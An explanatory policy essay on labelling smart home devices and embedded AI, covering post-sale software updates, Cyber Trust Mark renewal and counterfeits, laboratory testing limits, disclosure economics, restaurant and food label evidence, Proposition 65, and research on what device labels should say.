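Presto Automation sold a voice system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. The Securities and Exchange Commission found in January 2025 that the company had claimed the system eliminated the need for human order-taking, when people had to step in for the vast majority of orders. A customer's voice could therefore reach a human listener. In a home, that possibility would matter more than whether the software was as capable as advertised.

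All three cases depended on specific claims about what the technology could do. The word "AI" alone on a toothbrush is much harder to challenge, because broad definitions of AI cover very simple software. In a 2023 post for businesses, the FTC warned that using an AI tool to develop a product is not the same as having AI in it. Regulators could start from that distinction, but a maker could still comply by adding a trivial model.

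### When an update makes the label wrong

Even a truthful label can become outdated, because companies can change a product after selling it. Google's alarm hub gained a voice assistant more than a year after going on sale, and other companies have since changed devices already in people's homes.

In March 2025, Amazon moved speech processing from some Echo speakers to the cloud. Until then, US owners of three Echo models could choose a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which made the speaker turn their speech into text and send Amazon only the text. Amazon gave them about two weeks' notice of the change and said that fewer than 0.03% of its customers used the setting. It moved those people to a setting under which Amazon receives each recording and deletes it after processing the request.

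The label "Can process your voice on the device" would have been true on an Echo's box in 2024 and false a year later, on the same hardware. Very few owners used the setting that kept processing on the device, but those who did presumably cared most about it, and some may have bought the speaker because of it. They could accept the change or stop using the voice assistant.

In December 2025, owners of LG televisions found that an update had installed a tile for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. They could hide the tile but not delete it. LG told The Verge that the tile was only a shortcut that opened Copilot in the television's web browser, that the microphone would work with it only if the owner agreed, and that a later update would let people remove the tile.

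It is hard to say whether LG's televisions had then become AI products. No new model ran inside them, and anyone could already open Copilot in the browser. The change would have made a label inaccurate if it listed the services that came with the set, but not if it listed only the components.

In October 2025, Google began offering to replace the assistant on existing speakers, including the first Google Home from 2016, with Gemini for Home, which is based on its large language models. Owners had to ask for the change at first, so they at least knew it was coming. A label printed in 2016 could not have described this kind of AI, because no consumer product used it yet.

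Updates can also make a device better than its label. A maker might move face recognition from its servers into the camera, or extend the support period. Freezing a product in the state described on its box would therefore be a poor remedy, because it would block these improvements as well as security fixes.

### Keeping a label current

An online registry, like the one planned for the Cyber Trust Mark, is the simplest remedy, because the maker can correct a product's entry at any time. But the entry is only as reliable as the maker, and few people will check it for a speaker they bought three years ago, so a registry mostly helps future buyers.

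Existing owners need a message about changes made after the sale. If a change affects their data, the company can also ask for consent again. The FTC has long held that a company generally needs people's express consent before applying a materially different privacy policy to data it has already collected, and in February 2024 it warned AI companies that quietly rewriting their terms could be unfair or deceptive. This protects old recordings better than future ones. Consent also means little if the speaker stops responding when the owner refuses. Owners would have a real choice if they could keep the old function or get some money back, but maintaining two versions of a product is expensive.

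Expiry dates deal with labels that nobody has updated. Once the date passes, the maker has to show again that the product meets the requirements or stop using the mark. The printed logo stays on the box, so shops and shoppers would have to check online whether it is still valid.

Checks after sale can catch changes before the expiry date. An inspector buys the product in a shop and tests the version that people are using. *Reply in Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024), by the privacy group EPIC, argues that Energy Star describes a product at one point in time, while a security mark such as the Cyber Trust Mark has to represent continued compliance. A camera can become insecure overnight when someone discovers a flaw, whereas a refrigerator's efficiency changes slowly.

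EPIC also wanted the auditors to be wholly independent of whoever first approved the product. An administrator that found fault with a product it had certified would be admitting its own mistake, and makers pay the administrators' fees. If no other independent body was available, EPIC suggested a laboratory run with a civil society group. It also wanted administrators and makers that break the rules to face penalties well above the profits they made while doing so. In a voluntary scheme, losing permission to use the mark may be a weak penalty, because the company can keep selling the product without it.

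The risk of lawsuits gives companies another incentive to label accurately, but it also gives cautious ones another reason not to apply. The FCC gave makers no "safe harbor", meaning protection from legal claims, for joining the programme. *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* points out that a company that uses the mark is making a statement about security and may have to defend it in court after a hack.

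### Three years or five

UL Solutions' *Call for Stakeholders* (2025) invited outside experts to help develop the renewal rules for the Cyber Trust Mark. A stakeholder committee recommended that products have to earn the mark again every five years, since renewing more often would mean more work and expense for makers. The FCC bureau in charge of the mark prefers three years, and wrote that five "does not adequately align with the fast-paced nature of IoT threat evolution", according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products*.

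At each renewal, the product would have to meet the current requirements, including any the FCC had added since the last certification. If new requirements arrived at random times, a certified product would go an average of 18 months before having to meet them under the three-year rule, and 30 months under the five-year rule. A maker that sold a product continuously for 15 years would certify it five times under the three-year rule and three times under the five-year rule.

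The bureau has the better argument. Under a five-year rule, a camera whose maker promises five years of updates might never be recertified while it is still supported. Many models sell for only a few years, so the extra burden would fall mainly on products that stay on sale longer, which are also the most likely to have changed.

Even with renewal every three years, an update could weaken a camera's security a month after certification, and the next renewal would be almost three years away. Checks after sale therefore matter more than whether renewal is required every three years or every five. The FCC may make these checks more frequent for cameras and children's products.

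The renewal period could also vary by product. Under the original plan, the stakeholder process would recommend how often "a given class" of products must renew, according to *FCC Announces Administrators for IoT Cybersecurity Labeling Program*. A light bulb could reasonably be recertified every five years and a camera every two. Different periods would be harder to explain to makers, but shoppers would only need to see whether a certification was current.

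Neither period helps the owner of a discontinued product much. Once a maker stops selling a camera, it has little commercial reason to pay for another certification, even if a million people still have one installed.

### Counterfeit marks

A company can print the mark without applying for it. The FCC is asking for ways to discourage counterfeits, and the problem extends beyond smart devices. In 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission asked the public how common fake certification marks are and what risks they create, with comments due by 6 July, according to Freyr Solutions' *WTO Circulates United States Proposal Addressing Counterfeit Certification Marks*.

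A QR code makes a counterfeit label harder to produce, but only if people scan it. Even then, a counterfeiter could link the code to a convincing copy of the registry page. The FCC is considering a government-hosted address, which would help because a shopper, or more realistically a shop's software, could recognise it.

Someone could get around this by copying a genuine code from another product, because the address would be real. The page would then show the other product's name, and a shopper would have to notice the mismatch, for example between two similar model numbers. Online marketplaces could catch the mismatch much more reliably by checking each listing against the registry before showing the mark. They could do this without opening a box, and the check would catch expired certifications as well as fake ones.

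In its notice, the FCC also asks for comments on how to handle complaints, products that no longer comply, and an administrator's departure from the programme (Geller). UL withdrew in 2025, before anyone had a certificate. If an administrator left over a similar dispute after approving hundreds of products, the FCC would have to decide whether shoppers could still trust the marks on them.

### What a laboratory can and cannot test

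An AI component is harder to test than a lock or a freezer because much of it may run on a server that the laboratory can't inspect. Some claims are still easy to check.

| Claim on a label | Can an outside laboratory test it? |
|---|---|
| "No microphone" | Yes, by opening the device |
| "Recognises faces without the internet" | Yes, by disconnecting it and trying |
| "Voice recordings stay in the home" | Largely, by monitoring its network traffic, but only for the software version tested |
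| "Recognises 98% of visitors" | Yes, for a stated set of people and conditions |
| "Never gives a child a dangerous answer" | No; tests can only put a limit on how often it happens |
| "We do not train AI on your recordings" | Not from the device; someone has to inspect the company's servers and records |

Even when a device encrypts its traffic, network tests can show the laboratory when it sends data, how much and to which address. Suppose someone tells a speaker to "turn off the kitchen lights". Five seconds of speech compressed to 16 kilobits per second is about 10 kilobytes, while the same words as text are 27 bytes. Encryption adds some data to both, but the difference should remain large enough to show whether the speaker sent the sound or only the words. The laboratory would have to keep watching for days, in case the device stored recordings and sent them later.

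Ren and colleagues (2019) used such methods on 81 household devices in laboratories in the US and Britain, and found that 72 contacted at least one company other than their maker. Many of those companies probably only rented out server space. The method is limited because researchers can tell from an address who received the data, but not what the recipient did with it.

Anselmi and colleagues (2024) tested Samsung and LG televisions for the kind of tracking that got Vizio into trouble. The sets sent data to tracking servers even when used only as screens for another device, such as a laptop. That traffic stopped when the researchers opted out. A laboratory could use the same test to verify a label stating that tracking can be turned off, and repeat it automatically after every update.

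Accuracy claims need an agreed set of test cases. A laboratory could show a doorbell a few thousand faces in daylight, at night and in the rain, and report how often it was wrong for each group of people. "98% accurate" means little without those details, since a camera could do well on average but badly on dark-skinned visitors at night. IntelliVision's claim that its software had no bias could have been tested this way before anyone installed it.

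Conversation is harder to test because a talking toy can produce an unlimited number of answers. Suppose it gives a dangerous answer in a share *p* of conversations. The chance that a laboratory sees none in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean conversations, the laboratory can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If 100,000 children each have one conversation a day, there could still be up to about 100 dangerous answers daily.

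The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real play. Thousands of five-minute tests could have missed the Kumma bear's worst answers, which came in long conversations. The result no longer holds if the toymaker switches to another model on its server.

Devices may also behave differently in a test. According to GAO, Consumer Reports and government inspectors had found that appliance makers could use computer controls to manipulate their energy results. A toy could similarly use a more expensive and careful model for laboratory accounts. Inspectors can reduce this risk by buying products anonymously and using them in ordinary homes.

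Laboratory tests of a doorbell can't show whether an employee watched its video, so claims about what happens on the company's servers need an audit. An auditor can examine contracts, access logs and deletion records, and interview staff. This can uncover careless or inconsistent practices, but it depends on the company's cooperation.

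## Do labels change what makers build?

A label can help even people who never read it if it leads makers to build better products. For example, every buyer benefits when a company supports a camera for five years instead of two.

The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 why makers may have little reason to improve products whose quality buyers can't see. Economists call this problem the market for lemons, after an American word for a bad used car. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secure camera costs $75 to make and shoppers would pay $90 for it if they could recognise it. An insecure one costs $40 to make and is worth $50 to them. If half the cameras are secure and shoppers can't tell which, they will pay no more than the average value, $70. The maker of the secure camera then loses at least $5 on each sale, so it cuts the security or stops making the camera. Shoppers are left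 with only insecure cameras, even though many would have paid more for a secure one than it costs to make.

Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* applies this argument to restaurants, where owners earn nothing extra for a clean kitchen if diners can't see it. A label could solve this by letting makers of better products charge more for them.

### When silence becomes a bad sign

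In theory, voluntary labels can reveal the quality of almost every product. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, each product's price equals the quality buyers expect, and a truthful label costs its maker 10. With no labels, everything sells for 50. A maker whose product has a quality of 90 would earn 80 after paying for a label, so it would be better off labeling. The same is true for any product with a quality above 60.

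Once those makers have labels, the unlabelled products are worth between 0 and 60, and buyers who realise this will pay 30 for them. Every maker whose product is worth more than 40 then gains by labelling it. The cut-off keeps falling, to 30, then 25, then 22.5, until it settles at 20. At that point, the unlabelled products are worth 10 on average, and a maker whose product is worth exactly 20 earns 10 with or without a label. Economists call this process unravelling.

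Whether labels change what makers build depends on buyers treating a missing label as a bad sign. If buyers assume that an unlabeled product is average, they keep paying 50 for it, and only makers above 60 disclose.

| | Buyers read silence correctly | Buyers assume silent products are average |
|---|---|---|
| Products with a label | Those above 20 | Those above 60 |
| Price of a silent product | 10 | 50 |
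| True average quality of silent products | 10 | 30 |
| What a maker gains by improving a product from 40 to 50 | 10 | Nothing |

The last row matters most for what makers build. With naive buyers, a maker at 40 discloses nothing, charges 50 and would charge the same after improving its product. A compulsory label restores the reward for improving, because buyers can then tell the maker's product apart from the others that had no label.

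### Do buyers notice what is missing?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, studied voluntary disclosure in a laboratory game. A sender knew a value that a receiver did not, and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. The sender did better when the receiver thought the value was high, while the receiver did better by judging it accurately. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Withholding bad news made sense because many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence, which senders predicted correctly on average.

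The receivers were naive when they did not get repeated feedback on their guesses. Device buyers are in much the same position, because they choose a camera every few years and may never learn that it was insecure. Three in ten participants in the American coupon experiment assumed that an unlabelled speaker was average. If the same share of device buyers do so and the price reflects the average expectation, the cut-off in the example rises from 20 to about 38, which leaves many mediocre products unlabelled.

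Sellers of high-quality products may also choose not to disclose. Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced voluntary hygiene grades for restaurants in 2011. Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58% of later inspections led to a grade online, and that the best A-grade restaurants were less likely to disclose than weaker ones with an A. They think some of the best restaurants stayed silent to show they had nothing to prove. A famous electronics brand might leave the Cyber Trust Mark off its products for the same reason, which would make it harder for shoppers to tell a confident maker from a careless one.

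### How many readers are enough?

A label can make an improvement worth its cost to the maker even if most customers don't read it. Suppose a company sells 100,000 cameras a year, earns $20 on each, and would have to spend $100,000 a year to provide longer security support. If a label showing short support would drive away 5% of its customers, the company would lose 5,000 sales, or $100,000, so it would do just as well to provide the longer support. The other 95% of customers would also get the updates.

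Security support costs roughly the same however many cameras a company sells. A company that sells 5,000 cameras earns only $100,000 from them, so the support would be worth providing only if the company expected to lose every customer without it. Hardware costs, by contrast, grow with sales. Adding a $3 chip that lets a camera recognise faces without a server would be worthwhile only if leaving it out would drive away 15% of customers, whatever the size of the company. On these assumptions, labels should affect software support at large brands first and have the least effect on small, anonymous sellers on online marketplaces.

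### Letter grades in restaurant windows

Jin and Leslie's study of Los Angeles restaurants is the best-known evidence that sellers respond to labels. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. Two months later the county began giving restaurants a card graded A, B or C to display in the window. Inspectors had visited for years, so the main change was that diners could see the result. Cities within the county made display compulsory at different times, which let Jin and Leslie separate the effect of the cards from other trends.

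One study found that restaurant hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's score had no effect on its revenue. Afterwards, an A grade brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Compulsory display improved hygiene only slightly more than voluntary display, but restaurants under the voluntary system may have improved early because they expected display to become compulsory in their city.

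Higher scores might also mean that inspectors had become more generous. To rule this out, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for food-related illness and found a 20% fall. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) showed that this fall can't be attributed to the cards. A huge salmonella outbreak in Southern California was already receding before the cards appeared. Applying the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading produced almost the same "effect".

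In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that illness fell in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, though not significantly compared with the rest of the south. They suggested that the cards might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. Their critics answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that adding only two earlier years of data removed the evidence of an effect. The critics have the better case because the outbreak explains the decline across the whole region without assuming that window cards in one county improved hygiene in others.

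Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so diners probably did respond to the cards, and restaurants had a reason to seek better grades. It is less certain how much cleaner the kitchens became. Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Restaurant Hygiene to Protect Public Health* reports that the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% to 83% by 2003, but it also mentions evidence that inspectors grew more lenient. Grades also rose in New York. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports that 35% more restaurants earned an A in the three years after grading began than in the three years before, and that an early analysis suggested a fall in infections.

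Device labels could have the same problem. Under the Cyber Trust Mark, makers will pay for the tests and may use their own accredited laboratories, so testers could face more pressure to be lenient than county inspectors did. If more cameras pass each year, the FCC will need another measure, such as how many labelled cameras attackers take over, to know whether the cameras have improved.

### Changing the recipe

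Food labels provide better evidence because researchers can measure what is in the food. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) combined 60 studies of labels and related measures from 11 countries. On average, labelling reduced artificial trans fat in products by 64% and sodium by 9%. The trans fat figure comes from only three studies, with a plausible range of 38% to 91%, and the sodium figure comes from only four.

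The meta-analysis found no significant change in calories, sugar or saturated fat, though few studies covered these. Mozaffarian, its senior author, pointed out in Tufts University's *Front and center* (2018) that both ingredients that changed were additives, which companies may find easier to alter than what the food naturally contains.

Some device features are like additives in that the product works without them. Google's alarm hub worked without its microphone, and a television can show a film without reporting it to advertisers. A label that disclosed such features might lead a maker to drop them. It is much less likely to lead a toymaker to take the language model out of a talking bear, because the toy would have little to offer without it.

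Chile's experience supports this distinction. Since 2016, the country has required packaged foods to carry a black warning for each of sugar, sodium, saturated fat and calories that exceeds a limit. In *Food Labeling Policies* (2025), Barahona, Otero and colleagues used Walmart's sales records to separate shoppers' responses from makers'. Shoppers bought 9% less sugar and 6% fewer calories per dollar, partly because they switched products and partly because companies changed recipes. Makers reformulated virtually all the yogurts that exceeded the limits, but only 5% of the cookies. Yogurt makers can replace sugar with cheap sweeteners, but cookies may crumble without sugar.

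Barahona and colleagues found that companies were also more likely to reformulate products already close to the limit, and that they often stopped just below it. A device maker could respond to a loosely written AI label in the same way. If the label applied to any camera that sends video to a server for analysis, the maker might have the camera send still pictures instead. California's ban on AI toys creates a similar incentive to remove a toy's memory.

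Substitutes can cause their own problems, as sweeteners did in yogurt. Mexico requires warnings about sugar and also a notice on products that contain sweeteners. *Product reformulation in non-alcoholic beverages and foods* (Salgado, Pedraza and colleagues, 2025) followed about 1,000 popular products there. The share of breads and cereals above the sodium limit fell by 63 percentage points, and the share of solid dairy products containing sweeteners fell by 29 points. The study had no comparison country, and its starting data were at least three years old when the labels were introduced, so other trends may have contributed. But most of the change came after the warnings took effect, not when the government announced them. A label for devices would also have to cover likely substitutes. If it covered only cameras, a maker could use radar to track people around a room without disclosing it.

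A warning also has little effect when every product on the shelf carries it. In Chile, 59% of spending was on types of food where virtually every product had a warning or none did. Shoppers rarely switched from one type of food to another because of the labels, so the warnings did little to help them choose within those types. Similarly, a "Contains AI" label would not help buyers choose between smart speakers, because all of them use speech recognition. A "Sends recordings to a server" label might help if some speakers process recordings only on the device.

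### Which labels get a response?

Shangguan and colleagues found no consistent difference between types of label, or between voluntary and compulsory ones, but they had so few studies of makers that they could easily have missed one. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* (Ganderats-Fuentes and Morgan, 2023) reviewed 39 studies of how food companies responded to these labels and found differences. Labels that rated a product with a warning, a colour or a score generally led companies to change recipes, while two studies of labels that only listed numbers found no effect. Compulsory labels had larger and more consistent effects than voluntary ones.

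Makers seem to avoid labels that put them under pressure. Two years after two food labels appeared in Britain, 62% of products carried the industry's own numerical label, and 30% carried the traffic-light label, which marks bad values in red. Voluntary labels that rated products generally reached less than 35% of the market, and companies tended to put them on their healthier foods. Canada's Health Check logo was on fewer than 5% of products ten years after its launch, and the programme closed in 2014.

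The Cyber Trust Mark is voluntary and positive, like the Canadian logo, which is a discouraging precedent. The mark judges the product, which should help, but makers that ignore it don't have to display a red warning. The European Union's Data Act makes notices compulsory, but they list types and amounts of data without judging them, much like the food labels that had no effect.

Direct evidence from device makers is scarce, and Singapore would be a good place to gather it. Researchers could compare the routers that makers sold there before and after labels became compulsory with the models they sold elsewhere. They would have to test the routers rather than rely on their labels, because a company can improve a label without improving the product, as with the iPhone apps that had false privacy labels.

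### The dispute over mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider oppose disclosure rules in general. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, an essay on their book of the same name, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". Their earlier article, *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, surveys lending, medical consent, contracts and constitutional rights. It mainly blames people's inability to use the information they receive, but also the politics behind disclosure laws and the incentives of the companies that carry them out. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) advise policymakers to decide which problems need meaningful regulation and then look for a response that would help.

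The main alternative view comes from an older book, *Full Disclosure* (2007), in which Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argued for "targeted transparency" and took the Los Angeles restaurant cards as their model. A diner sees one letter at the door, just when deciding whether to go in. Ho and colleagues note that this part of the book relies entirely on the Los Angeles evidence, including the doubtful fall in illness. Ben-Shahar and Schneider themselves once called the cards an "emblem of simplification", though they later doubted the size of the health effect.

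Other scholars objected that the two had overreached. In a series of essays on the book in The Regulatory Review, one contributor accuses them of ignoring many situations in which disclosure seems to work. Another largely accepts that disclosure fails but describes it as a fig leaf for governments that have not regulated the market.

Disclosure can work without informing most buyers, as long as it is simple enough to worry the seller and the seller can respond cheaply. Chile's yogurts have less sugar even for people who never look at the warnings. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's case against disclosure mostly concerns whether people understand what they read and choose better as a result. They are right about many of the notices that come with smart devices. Shoppers don't compare privacy policies, and Vizio's vague tracking setting didn't help its customers.

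### Removing the worst products

A minimum standard doesn't depend on anyone reading a label. In 2004 Denmark limited artificial trans fat in certain food ingredients instead of labelling it. Ganderats-Fuentes and Morgan cite an estimate that the limit prevented 26.5 deaths from heart disease per 100,000 people a year. Labels greatly reduced trans fat in the studies that Shangguan and colleagues combined, but shoppers could still buy products whose makers hadn't reduced it.

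In the earlier example, suppose a government bans products with quality below 30. If the makers of those products improve them just enough to comply, average quality rises from 50 to 54.5. If the makers leave the market instead, the average rises to 65, though some people may no longer be able to afford a device. Either way, the buyer of the worst product is better off only if the cheapest legal one is worth its price to them.

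A minimum standard can also make a voluntary label less common. If the worst products leave the market, quality runs from 30 to 100, so an unlabelled product is a safer purchase and its maker has less reason to label it. When buyers correctly infer the average quality of unlabelled products, the cut-off for disclosing rises from 20 to 50. Unlabelled products are now worth 40 on average instead of 10, so the drop in labelling is not a serious drawback, but it means a regulator shouldn't judge a label by how many products carry it.

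Los Angeles combined letter grades with a minimum standard for restaurants. A restaurant that scored below 70 had to fix the faults at once, and the county could close it. Britain combines disclosure and minimum standards less completely for connected devices, since it bans shared default passwords but sets no minimum support period. Shoppers will have less to check under the European Union's five-year minimum.

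Standards suit security particularly well because much of the harm from a hijacked device falls on strangers, so even a fully informed buyer would choose too little security. Face recognition on doorbells also affects strangers, such as couriers, who have no say in the purchase. A label might even increase sales of these doorbells, because some buyers want the feature. To protect couriers, a rule would have to limit what a doorbell may do with the faces of people who haven't consented.

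Labels have an advantage over mandatory standards when reasonable buyers want different things. One person may want a speaker that learns their habits and another may find this intrusive, so a ban or a requirement would disappoint one of them. A standard also gives makers no reason to do better than the minimum, and regulators can set it badly, especially for a technology that changes quickly. Food regulators could limit trans fat because a laboratory can measure it. To set a standard for what a talking toy says to a child, a government would first have to decide which answers are unacceptable and how often a toy may give one.

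## What should a label for embedded AI say?

The shortest possible AI label is "Contains AI". Information theory, the mathematics of communication, offers a way to measure how little that would tell a shopper. If a share *p* of products contain AI, and shoppers know this share, then learning whether a particular product does provides this much information on average:

information = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

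The information in a label can be measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If half of all doorbells contain AI, a label that says whether one contains AI carries 1 bit. If 95% do, it carries about 0.29 bits on average.

When 95% of products contain AI, a "Contains AI" label gives a shopper only 0.07 bits of information, because the shopper expected it, while its absence gives 4.3 bits. Even averaged over all products, most of the information comes from the few without the label. Once nearly every product has AI, labeling the exceptions would make more sense.

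A more specific label can carry more information. If half of doorbells recognise faces, half talk to visitors, and the two features are unrelated, a label that says whether a doorbell has each feature carries 2 bits. Bits measure surprise, not usefulness, so a serial number carries many bits but doesn't help anyone choose a doorbell. But a statement that is true of almost every product can't help buyers choose either.

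### California's experience with Proposition 65

California has tried something similar with chemicals. Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, requires businesses with at least ten employees to warn people before exposing them to chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. The list has grown to about 900 chemicals. Private citizens can sue over a missing warning, and penalties can reach $2,500 per violation per day.

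A business doesn't need to warn if the exposure is low enough, but it has to prove this in court. Putting up a sign is cheaper than testing a product and defending the result, and the law has no comparable penalty for unnecessary warnings. Warnings have therefore spread to car parks, hotels and furniture. In 2018 a judge ruled that coffee sellers had to warn about acrylamide, which forms when beans roast. The state responded by exempting coffee the next year.

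Many of the warnings don't name a chemical, so a shopper can't tell whether a warning signals a serious risk or is just a legal precaution. California changed its rules in 2025 so that even the short version will have to name at least one chemical, and businesses have until 2028 to comply.

Proposition 65 has probably done more to change products than to inform shoppers. Researchers at the Silent Spring Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed 32 manufacturers and retailers, most of which said the law had led them to reformulate products. An AI label is less likely to have this effect, because a talking doorbell needs its language model.

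An AI label with a loose definition of AI and heavy penalties would recreate the incentive to over-warn. A maker unsure whether its washing machine counts as AI would print the label to avoid a penalty.

### Where to set the threshold

Legal definitions of AI are often broad enough to include a thermostat that learns when people get up. Narrowing the definition to particular techniques, such as neural networks, wouldn't help much, because shoppers don't care which technique recognises their faces, and a maker could avoid the label by switching to another.

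A better threshold would depend on what the AI does. A product could need an entry about AI if it does any of the following:

- identifies people, or sorts them by traits such as age or mood
- holds conversations, or generates text, sound or pictures
- takes actions with serious consequences, such as spending money or unlocking a door
- works out people's habits and sends the results outside the home.

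The last condition deals with the thermostat, which does learn something personal. Its owner has little to worry about if the schedule stays inside the thermostat, but may want to know if the company's servers hold a record of when the house is empty.

| Product | AI entry? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Washing machine that estimates the weight of a load | No | It learns nothing about people, and its mistakes cost little |
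| Thermostat that learns when people get up | Only if the schedule leaves the home | The schedule shows when people are in |
| Refrigerator that recognises milk | No | It only observes food |
| Refrigerator that orders more milk | Yes | It spends the owner's money |
| Camera that recognises faces without a server | Yes | It identifies people, including visitors |

A refrigerator that orders groceries is a realistic case. For *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) told participants that smart fridges restock groceries and commonly collect credit card information to do so.

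Some cases would remain difficult. A doorbell that reports "a man in a brown uniform" doesn't identify him, but it would still need an entry because it generates a description. Regulators would also have to decide which actions have serious consequences. But a maker could stay below this threshold only by removing a function or keeping data in the home, and many buyers would welcome either change.

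### What experts and buyers wanted to know

The Carnegie Mellon University team behind the layered label has done the most detailed research on what a device label should contain. Emami-Naeini and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately and then reconsider after seeing a summary of one another's arguments. They interviewed 22 privacy and security experts, compiled 47 facts that a label might include, and surveyed the experts twice about which to keep.

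A majority wanted 12 of the facts on the package and 13 on a linked web page. The package facts included the types of sensor, the types of data and the date when security updates end. The web page facts included the purpose of collecting data, what a company could infer from it, and whether the device works without the internet. In the last round, each expert saw only a third of the facts, so about seven people judged each one and four votes made a majority. Another panel might well have divided the facts differently.

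The experts disagreed about where to state whether the device still works with its "smart" features, such as a thermostat's learning function, turned off. Emami-Naeini and colleagues put this information on the web page because it isn't directly about privacy or security. It would be one of the main entries on an AI label because it shows whether the buyer can have the product without the AI.

Fifteen people who had bought connected devices then looked at prototype labels on boxes for two invented security cameras. They understood everything on the package but didn't see "identifiable" data as risky, perhaps because people buy a security camera to identify someone.

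The interviews also changed the label. Some experts had wanted the list of companies that receive or buy the data to appear only online, where the maker could update it. All 15 consumers were concerned about sharing and selling, and eight considered them among the most important facts, so the researchers moved both to the package. They also overruled the experts about where the company stores data. The experts thought this was irrelevant to privacy and security, but most of the consumers could explain the trade-off between storing data on a device and in the cloud.

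A label can be useful to people who aren't shopping. One consumer pointed out that journalists and consumer groups would read the technical details online and warn people about anything suspicious. An expert suggested that requiring a company to list a device's open network ports, which attackers can use to get in, would encourage it to leave few open.

### Facts that influence buyers and facts that mislead them

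Emami-Naeini and colleagues later tested 16 facts, nearly all from this label, in a survey of 1,371 Americans. Each participant imagined buying a smart speaker or smart light bulb and saw three label entries, one at a time. Each entry described either good or bad practice, with a short explanation in plain language.

The table shows how some entries changed the odds that someone became more willing to buy, compared with an entry saying that the company collects data for the device's functions.

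| Subject | Good practice | Bad practice |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing data | None: odds 18.5 times higher | With third parties: 10.8 times lower |
| Selling data | None: 11.1 times higher | To third parties: 24 times lower |
| Keeping data in the cloud | Not at all: 13.7 times higher | Indefinitely: 8.5 times lower |
| Security updates | Automatic: 4.3 times higher | None: 8.4 times lower |
| Inferring traits, preferences and behaviour | None: 3.9 times higher | Yes: 5.9 times lower |
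| Security audits | Internal and external: 1.6 times higher | None: 4.1 times lower |

These figures are better for ranking facts than for predicting sales. Participants saw each entry alone, and the researchers expected it to have less effect on a full label in a real shop. The comparison entry was unpopular, which makes the good practices look more attractive than they would beside a product with no label. Still, the entry most closely related to AI, which covered what the company infers about people, mattered less than the entries on sharing, selling or keeping data.

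Some accurate entries gave people the wrong impression. Industry guidelines recommend fixing the most serious security flaws within a month, so the researchers expected "average time to patch: 1 month" to reassure buyers. Instead, 78% thought it made the device riskier, and 67% became less willing to buy it. Many didn't know whether a month was fast or slow, and most wanted fixes within days. A few participants assumed that a device needing patches must be insecure. Of the 125 people who saw "security update: none", 5 thought the device was so secure that it didn't need updates.

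The comparison entry failed for a different reason. It said the company collected data "to provide the main device features, improve services, and help develop new features". Only 15 of 123 people found this reassuring, while 53 said they didn't trust manufacturers to do what they said. Their suspicion was reasonable, because the wording could also cover training an AI model on a family's conversations. A label should mention training separately rather than include it under "improving services".

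Emami-Naeini and colleagues recommended explaining why a company follows a practice, how it could help or harm the buyer, and what the buyer can control. These explanations wouldn't fit on a package, so they proposed putting them in expandable sections online. They also wanted to move how long a company keeps data from the web page to the package, because this information had a strong effect.

### Grades and seals for AI

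Other researchers and standards bodies have designed labels for AI itself. Germany's association for electrical engineering, VDE, published VDE SPEC 90012 in April 2022. It grades AI systems from A to G on qualities such as transparency, fairness and robustness, and is modeled on the energy labels on household appliances (VDE, 2022). Hallensleben (2023), who led the project, gave the sample result "Privacy A, Transparency D, Fairness B".

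The grades come from a tree with four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. For a doorbell, the value might be fairness, and one criterion might be that it recognises all visitors equally well. An indicator would be how often it makes mistakes with different groups, and the observables would be the possible test results. An assessor works up the tree from the observables to a grade for the value. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, a summary by Adra, a European AI and robotics association, notes that the scheme could be the basis for a trust label on products that need a particularly high level of trust.

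Separate grades stop a company from hiding poor privacy behind good fairness. But while an appliance's energy label reports one physical quantity, each of these grades combines several judgments, so whoever sets the weights largely determines the grade. Suppose a doorbell scores 90 out of 100 for fairness in daylight and 30 at night. If both count equally, it gets 60. If night counts for only a fifth, it gets 78, even though its fairness at night hasn't changed.

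The nutrition label has inspired similar labels for data and AI. A "Data Set Nutrition Label" summarises the data that developers use to train a model. In 2023 the American software company Twilio introduced "AI Nutrition Facts", which list details including the underlying model, whether it is trained on customer data and whether a human is involved. These facts are more specific than a grade for transparency, but they suit a business buying software. The name of a language model would mean little to most people buying a doorbell.

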